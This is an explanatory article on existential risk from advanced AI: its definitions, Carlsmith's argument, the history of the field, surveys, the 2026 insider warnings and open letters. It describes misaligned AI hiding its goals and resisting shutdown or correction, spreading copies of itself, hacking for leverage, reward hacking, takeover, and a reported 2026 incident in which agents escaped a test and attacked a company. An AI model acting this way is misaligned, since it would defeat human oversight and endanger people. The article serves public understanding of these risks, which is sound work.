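# Existential risk from advanced AI: who recognises the concern, and who disputes it

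## What is the concern, and what counts as recognising it?

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that AI systems more capable than today's will cause human extinction or equally permanent harm to humanity. Some AI researchers, officials and company heads take this possibility seriously, while others in the same professions think the risk is remote or the idea is confused. For decades, mostly philosophers and a few computer scientists discussed the subject, but the law now addresses it too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI-testing group Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which both require developers of highly capable models to address the risk of losing control of them.

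### Extinction, disempowerment and recoverable catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the usual definition of existential risk: a risk whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail what that life could become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) relays an example of extinction from Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, and colleagues, in which AI systems whose energy use keeps growing capture all of the sun's light and leave none for life on Earth.

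Permanent disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. For example, AI systems might run the factories, banks and armies while people live on, perhaps comfortably, but can never again change what the systems do through what they vote for or refuse to do. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) also count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as existential. People could establish such a regime using AI as a tool.

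A large but recoverable catastrophe ranks below these. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow eventual recovery, such as the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. This class differs from the existential one because humanity can recover, whatever the death toll. A war that killed half of humanity would be recoverable if the other half could rebuild, while an endless captivity would be existential even if it were painless.

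The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must be early extinction rather than extinction as such. In 2022, Congress defined existential risk in the U.S. Code as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, with a separate entry for "global catastrophic risk", which covers events that set civilisation back worldwide. Under the statute, the permanent disempowerment of humanity would not be an existential risk if everyone stayed alive.

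*California SB 53* (2025) sets a far lower threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one where a developer's model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. By comparison, a tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people. A company can therefore publish a plan for "catastrophic risk" under that law without having considered extinction.

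### The argument that people could lose control

Most of the worry about AI in particular rests on one argument, which uses a few terms that need defining. The definitions below come from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and superintelligence is AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond the human level, though Casper and Mindermann warn that other authors use these words differently. Loss of control means that advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

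The argument starts from the possibility that AI will become more capable than people. People dominate other species largely because they plan, communicate and invent better, and nothing suggests that the human brain marks the limit of these abilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that a neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at around two billion cycles, and that a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, while a brain must fit inside a skull. AI might surpass people gradually, or it might do so quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Carlsmith puts less weight on such a sudden jump than some writers do, and the argument does not depend on one.

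Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is hard partly because developers train these systems rather than write out the systems' goals line by line. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned something that looked like the intended goal only under the training conditions. A misaligned system need not hate anyone, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) corrects the common belief that it would have to be conscious.

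A capable system with the wrong goal is harmless if it cannot act, so the argument needs a third step, in which the system gains the means to act. This step rests on the idea that power is useful for almost any purpose. Whatever a system is trying to bring about, it will do better with money, computers and influence, and worse if somebody switches it off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how a system might spread copies of itself through the internet, hack into critical systems for bargaining leverage, or just persuade people to leave it plugged in. It may not have to take much by force. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to lead people to voluntarily give AI systems more resources and wider permissions.

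Last, people fail to correct the problem in time. Carlsmith contrasts misaligned AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup. A strategic system that expects its operators to change its goals has a reason to hide those goals and resist the change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a view, held by some people, that there would be only one chance, because whoever activates a superintelligence before solving alignment can never regain control of it or alter its goals. A slower version of the argument involves no rebellion. Casper and Mindermann include cases in which people passively cede control as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, until no one is in a position to take it back.

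Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises, each of which supposes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
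3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and on a large scale, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

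The probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the six premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Giving each premise 60 per cent yields about 5 per cent overall, while giving each 80 per cent yields about 26 per cent. Modest differences over the premises therefore produce large differences over the conclusion. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021 and above 10 per cent by May 2022, and he warned that it was subjective and highly unstable.

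Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, restates the premises more plainly: some systems will pursue goals over long periods, some of those goals will conflict with human ones, some of the systems will seek power, and the result will be permanent disempowerment. The version in public debate is blunter. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning, attributes to 12 speakers some form of the claim that misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, with the added step that most possible goals leave no place for people. Carlsmith's premises do not require a claim this strong. Critics dispute nearly every step in both versions.

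### Other routes to catastrophe

AI could do enormous harm even when it works exactly as its makers intended, because people could misuse it. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Solving alignment would not remove this danger and could increase it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AGI that reliably does what its users want would also let them take control of humanity, if they so chose.

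A military accident involves neither a hostile user nor a system with goals of its own. Suppose that software in an early-warning network mistakes a group of satellites for missiles, and a commander with four minutes to decide believes the warning. Stix and colleagues call such faults "pure malfunctions", distinguish them from misalignment, and think that some would occur even if researchers solved alignment. They list military use among the high-stakes settings where such a fault could cascade. The result might be a nuclear war, which Grey and Segerie place among the catastrophes that humanity could eventually recover from.

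Anyone trying to find out who shares the concern has to distinguish these routes, because a general worried about the satellites and a researcher worried about the six premises may both tell an interviewer that AI could be catastrophic.

### Four kinds of recognition

A person or an institution can recognise existential risk from AI in at least four ways: naming it, estimating its probability, signing or adopting a text about it, and giving something up because of it.

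Naming the concern is the form of recognition that is easiest to find and easiest to misread. For example, Stix and colleagues looked for an agreed definition of "loss of control" and did not find one. Some definitions require the loss to be permanent. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include any scenario in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers", which could cover a merely disobedient chatbot. In American defence documents, the phrase can refer to an enemy seizing a nuclear weapon, stolen information or a mishap in air combat. Stix and colleagues sort the cases into "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and of maximal severity, such as human extinction. Only the last is existential,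 but a search for the phrase in defence papers would pick up all of these uses.

Some people go further and state a probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, informally called p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a range from zero, for the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, through about 50 per cent, for Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to almost 100 per cent, for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two writers who have long warned of the danger. These numbers are less comparable than they look, because estimates can cover different outcomes and periods. Without a date and a definition of doom, a p(doom) indicates little more than roughly how worried someone is. Carlsmith's figure covers disempowerment by one route before 2070, while the forecasting site Metaculus asks about extinction or near-extinction by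 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Metaculus users' mean estimate in March 2026 as 5 per cent from all causes, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points.

Signing or adopting a text puts a name behind specific words that others can quote back. Many AI scientists and company heads did this in 2023 when they signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. Whether the name belongs to a person or an organisation needs checking. For example, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the text by Casper and Mindermann, which treats loss of control as a research priority, but they did so as individuals, and their contributions do not mean that their employers have adopted it.

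Giving something up is the most persuasive of the four, provided the reason is known. A developer that delays a profitable model, or a ministry that abandons a useful weapon, has given stronger evidence that it recognises the concern than one that publishes principles. But companies also delay products that aren't ready, and ministries also cancel weapons to save money.

An organisation can easily do some of the four without the others. An invented ministry of defence, for example, publishes a strategy paper with a sentence about AI escaping human control, which an official copied from an ally's paper. No one at the ministry has estimated the chance of this, no unit is responsible for thinking about it, and the budget for autonomous drones doubles the same year. The ministry has named the risk and done nothing else. The chief executive of an invented company tells a podcast that the chance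 of human extinction from AI is 15 per cent and signs an open letter saying so, while the company releases every model on schedule. The chief executive has named the risk, given a number and signed a letter, but the company has not visibly given anything up. A quieter competitor has never mentioned extinction in public. Its directors privately fear that they could not control a new model, so they hold it back for eight months and lose two large customers. An outsider who counted statements would rank this competitor last of the three.

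### What recognition cannot establish

Even if every ministry and company did all four, it would not follow that the risk is large. A person can sign, speak and spend money over a danger that seems unlikely, because the stakes are so high. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people, for example, is 80 million deaths in expectation. Recognition of that kind shows that somebody thinks the risk is worth attention, but they may still believe the catastrophe will probably never happen.

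The number of people who believe the risk is real is weaker evidence than it seems, because they did not form their views independently. They read the same few books, and some chose their careers because the argument had already convinced them. If a thousand people sign a letter after reading the same essay, the letter is mostly evidence that the essay is persuasive. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Field (2025), which found that experts disagree about p(doom) partly because some have had more contact than others with the main ideas of AI safety. This could mean that informed people worry more or that worried people inform themselves, and the finding alone does not show which. Institutions also have other motives for recognising the concern, such as wanting to look responsible or to match an ally's position. Equally, a ministry's silence is not evidence that the risk is small.

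Expert opinion deserves some weight when the experts have examined evidence that others have not. That weight comes from the evidence, which must bear on the steps of the argument: whether AI systems acquire goals that nobody intended, whether they act on them, and whether people can stop them. Casper and Mindermann call loss-of-control assessment more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. They describe recent experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown as early evidence about component capabilities, but not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

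## How did the concern become a research field, and what do its researchers believe now?

By 1965, when the most impressive learning machines played checkers, mathematicians had stated most steps of the argument that people could lose control of AI. Few researchers tried to study any of those steps on working systems until about fifty years later.

### From Turing to Bostrom

The British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio, predicted that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing gave this only a few sentences at the end and did not explain why a machine would want control. Most of the talk is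 about how to build a thinking machine by starting with a simple one and educating it. A schoolmaster would use two keys to deliver the equivalents of pleasure and pain. Developers now do something similar when they train models with rewards, and much of the present worry is that a model may not learn what its developers intended.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that a machine could do great harm without wanting anything for itself. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner is bankrupt before he knows to stop it. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from war games might likewise win on points at the cost of the country's survival. He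 wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Alignment researchers still describe their problem in much the same way.

Wiener argued that people might not be able to switch a machine off in time, because an operator must first know that something is going wrong, and a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over for lack of feedback about where the limbs are. Wiener also argued that a machine can produce things its maker did not put in. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, checkers programs of the time could beat the people who had programmed them. He still expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of reasoning for a long time.

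I. J. Good (1966), a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines might quickly overtake people. In a paper usually dated to 1965, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, beginning what researchers now call recursive self-improvement and leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition has to hold before the explosion starts.

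Good's reasoning doesn't rule out that the improvements shrink, even if each machine is better than its designer. If every generation gains half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, but it has no limit if the gains don't shrink. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence as an open problem. Researchers still argue about it, now with data on how much AI speeds up AI research.

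Yudkowsky did more than anyone to turn these scattered remarks into a continuing programme of work. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* traces the debate about superhuman AI to online forums in the 1990s, and notes that Yudkowsky at first believed such AI would be friendly. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to hasten superintelligence. He then came to think that a superintelligence would be friendly only if somebody worked out in advance how to make it so, and the institute took this up as a mathematical problem. By the time he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's Nate Soares, he no longer expected anyone to solve it in time. He "rejects a polite percentage" for the risk, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts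 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion. A post there, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, remarks on how strongly Wiener's article overlaps with the forum's themes. The overlap came as a surprise, which suggests that the forum's members had worked out at least some of these ideas independently.

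Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to people who did not read such forums. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. He also developed the idea that power is useful for almost any of those goals. He coined the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that has been hiding bad goals stops behaving well because people can no longer correct it. If this is possible, passing a safety test is weak evidence of safety, and it becomes weaker as systems get better at recognising tests. Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended the book.

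### Alignment becomes machine-learning work

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about superintelligence. The attendees discussed a list of research priorities, which the institute published with an open letter. Musk then gave $10 million for research, and by July the institute had awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 teams. This was little compared with what companies were spending on AI, but academics could now apply for grants to work on AI safety without first persuading a sceptical department. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, soon became a much larger funder, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

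The paper that gave machine-learning researchers something definite to do was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, calls it influential and names two of its authors, Paul Christiano and the future Anthropic founder Dario Amodei. The paper divides accidents into five problems, which it illustrates with a cleaning robot:

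- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** People cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from the little they do check.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
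- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

A researcher can build a small version of each problem and measure whether a proposed solution helps. None of the problems requires a superintelligence, and Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues deliberately left out the extreme scenarios. Someone who thought Bostrom's book was nonsense could still work on reward hacking, and many such people probably have. The amount of alignment research since 2016 is therefore a poor measure of how many people believe AI poses an existential risk.

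The companies had their own reasons to take an interest in alignment research, which produced one of the industry's most valuable techniques. In 2017 the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human judgements, which Christiano helped to invent and researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person compares two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system is trained to score well according to that model. With about 900 such comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody had managed to specify well by hand. The method later made ChatGPT possible and helped to speed up the race to develop AI, which many alignment researchers now want to slow.

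Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Others left OpenAI to start Anthropic, partly because of the same debate about safety. Research terms from 2016 now appear in job titles, and Anthropic has a head of scalable oversight.

### What safety leaders told a survey in February 2026

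The Centre for Effective Altruism, which encourages people to use their money and careers to do the most good, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Before the 2026 meeting, its organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent. Nine people answered 70 per cent or more, which pulls the mean above the median.

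These figures are not a clean measure of p(doom), because the question does not mention AI. One respondent's probability came mostly from the indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question also does not separate death from loss of control. Another respondent put extinction below 10 per cent and permanent disempowerment considerably higher, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third did not count it as disempowerment if people as they are today were gone but human preferences still had a major influence. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given quite different answers.

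The median respondent thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

In memos for the meeting, attendees disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought the problem might be solvable, and that developers had already substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable. They also disagreed about whether AI could do the alignment research. Some thought this strategy was workable, while others asked how it differed from a plan to "build a superintelligence and hope for the best".

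Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. For preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the average answer leaned slightly towards fewer resources, almost entirely because of respondents who expected AGI after 2032. When asked to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more money, only 15 per cent chose technical safety research. Respondents could still consider misaligned AI the largest problem, since they were asked where additional money should go and may have thought other problems were more neglected.

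Readers of the published results objected that the organisers had surveyed people who already agreed. One described a circular process in which organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them memos by the most prominent holders of those ideas, poll them, and then report that the field's leaders agree. This critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another pointed out that researchers who worry about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

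One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who are concerned about it, but doubted that the memos had swayed many answers. Attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another critic thought this missed the point, because several groups that worry about existential risk, including Yudkowsky's circle, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, disagree with one another. An attendee estimated that about half of the groups this critic listed were decently represented.

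The organiser's reply addresses the influence of the memos better than the choice of guests. The 25 per cent median comes from people invited to discuss existential risk, so it is very weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, which larger surveys measure. The answers are better evidence of disagreement within the field, because the highest was 19 times the lowest even in a group chosen partly for its shared concern.

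### The warnings of September 2026

Seven months later, researchers inside the leading companies began saying such things in public under their own names. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of text, rather than on safety. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces posts in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends.

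In the second statement, Coxon was reporting what other people think, and he qualified it himself. He said that many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he told CNN the next evening that he feared AI making itself more intelligent, rather than what the models could already do.

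Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. In the same exchange he wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than the company had expected. The Los Angeles Times summarised the risk as more than 10 per cent "this decade", which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and shortens Hubinger's timeframe by about six years.

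Samuel Marks, Anthropic's head of scalable oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to find a safe path at the current pace.

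VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, admitted that outsiders could not validate such warnings, but thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. That access gives insiders better evidence about how capable the models are and how fast they are improving. It helps much less with the later steps of the argument, because nobody inside a company has seen a superintelligence. Their estimates of the risk are therefore rough. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that week that 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

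VandeHei and Allen also reassured their readers that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level threat, which was out of date almost at once. Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, announced that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. As Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano argued that AI may soon fully automate AI research, and that six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He also argued that training by reward can give AI agents an incentive to seek power and conceal what they are doing. He acknowledged that the evidence for a rapid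 explosion in AI progress was uncertain, and his forecast for full automation ranged from several months to several years.

He went further in three public lectures in November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, began by claiming there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would run things as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen opposing the American military. He thought many people would probably die. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip", but only if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped they would be more careful and that the true figure was much lower, and he said any such number was a subjective opinion with no model behind it.

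Christiano differs from Hubinger over how close the danger is. He sees a material risk within 6 to 12 months, and he regards recent behaviour as a warning, especially the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company. But he too fears future systems much more capable than today's. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) notes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016. So the events of 2026 seem to have changed his mind mainly about the date. His view is therefore weaker evidence for the underlying argument, which he accepted long ago, than for the speed of recent progress.

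Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind until July, issued his own warning the week after Coxon's. He said he believed that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to prevent it might be running out (Abraham and Kalia, Reuters, 2026). He gave no probability, and said a safe course was possible if the companies coordinated to end their race.

### The Palisade interviews

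Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put it at at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, expected that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

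The speakers drew different conclusions about their own careers. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Irving thought the companies exaggerated how trapped they were in a race, since any of them could stop on its own. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of what she said, because an AI company paid her.

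Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, relays Palisade's account of how it found these people. Palisade approached them through personal contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams were over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews by then and released 12. Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee among the 12, went on to head Palisade. The interviews show that some well-informed people hold these views and will defend them on camera, but they cannot show how common the views are among the thousands of people who work at the three companies.

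Some employees left over safety without sharing the fear of extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October because he thought the company's culture was too careless, but thezvi describes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as not very worried about existential risk.

Those who stayed were divided too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes a November Axios investigation that found open disagreement inside both companies, based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Some researchers thought people would always be able to outwit and control AI, however powerful it became. Others believed it had already crossed a critical threshold and wanted all training of new models to stop.

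## What have open letters and joint statements said, and who signed them?

Five well-known texts have addressed the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in 2015 and *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The Center for AI Safety followed with its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Employees of AI companies published the latest, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. More than a thousand of them signed it, including Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Bilal Chughtai, who issued their warnings that September.

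| Text | Organiser | Request | Names extinction? | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | No | 11,251 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Yes | More than 350 at release |
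| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Only in the preamble | 134,015 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | No | 1,324 by 2 August 2026 |

The requests have varied in strength. Signatories asked for research in 2015 and an immediate halt in March 2023, but the statement two months later only set out priorities. In 2025 signatories called for a prohibition with conditions, and in 2026 the employees asked only for the means to slow down later. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have signed only the milder texts.

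### From research to a pause

More than 70 people had signed the research letter by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Nearly 7,000 had signed by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* later that year. The signatories agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and mentioned "potential pitfalls" without describing any.

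Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed this letter, as did Yann LeCun, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI. In 2016 Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. This was consistent with signing the letter, which had not claimed otherwise. No prominent researcher is known for refusing to sign it, probably because it contained so little to object to.

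The pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, was much more demanding. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. A week after the letter's date, Kahn (2023) reported a first count of over 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

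The letter does not mention extinction. Its signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but also asked about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs. Someone concerned only about jobs could have signed it sincerely, so the 31,810 signatures are not a count of people who fear permanent disempowerment.

People refused to sign the letter for nearly opposite reasons. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that it understated the danger and asked for too little. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied on Twitter that he had signed and said he disagreed with the premise. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at an MIT event in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose 2021 paper on language models is the first source in the letter's notes, objected that it focused on imaginary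 future minds instead of harm companies were already doing.

Hinton did not sign the March letter either. He told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google in public while he worked there, and he told CNN that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. He was nevertheless concerned, and by May he had left Google and was warning about the dangers of AI.

No leading developer paused, and The Decoder later judged that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. The blogger thezvi, who thought the letter was deeply flawed and so declined to sign it, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that it did some harm to its own cause. The blogger complains that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about future AI, as if all such people had wanted the pause.

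### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that the world should treat "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, together with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagree about all three can sign it. Signatories might put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and expect superintelligence in five years or fifty. "Mitigating" the risk could mean funding research, licensing developers, banning superintelligence, or making sure that a careful company builds it first, which is what some company heads think they are doing.

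The Center for AI Safety's statement also doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so people who worry about misuse can sign it alongside people who worry about the AI itself. There is little doubt that it means human extinction, because the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of a threat to human existence in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023) nevertheless remarked that the signatories had not clarified what might become extinct.

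This vagueness brought in people whom the pause letter had put off. The March letter had named a model and a length of time, and possible signatories could object to either. Altman, who had objected to the details in April, signed the one-sentence statement in May, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signing did not commit them to any specific action. Other signatories included Hinton, Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the cryptographer Martin Hellman, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and several professors at Chinese universities.

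The organisers wanted broad support, and explained on the Center for AI Safety's site that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They said a short text would create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. Researchers may worry privately for years but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, unaware that their colleagues are doing the same. A public list of names can end that silence even if nobody on it has learned anything new about AI. The announcement on LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can hold in public without seeming extreme.

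By that standard the statement worked very well, but it is a poor guide to what the signatories wanted done, and they soon disagreed about that.

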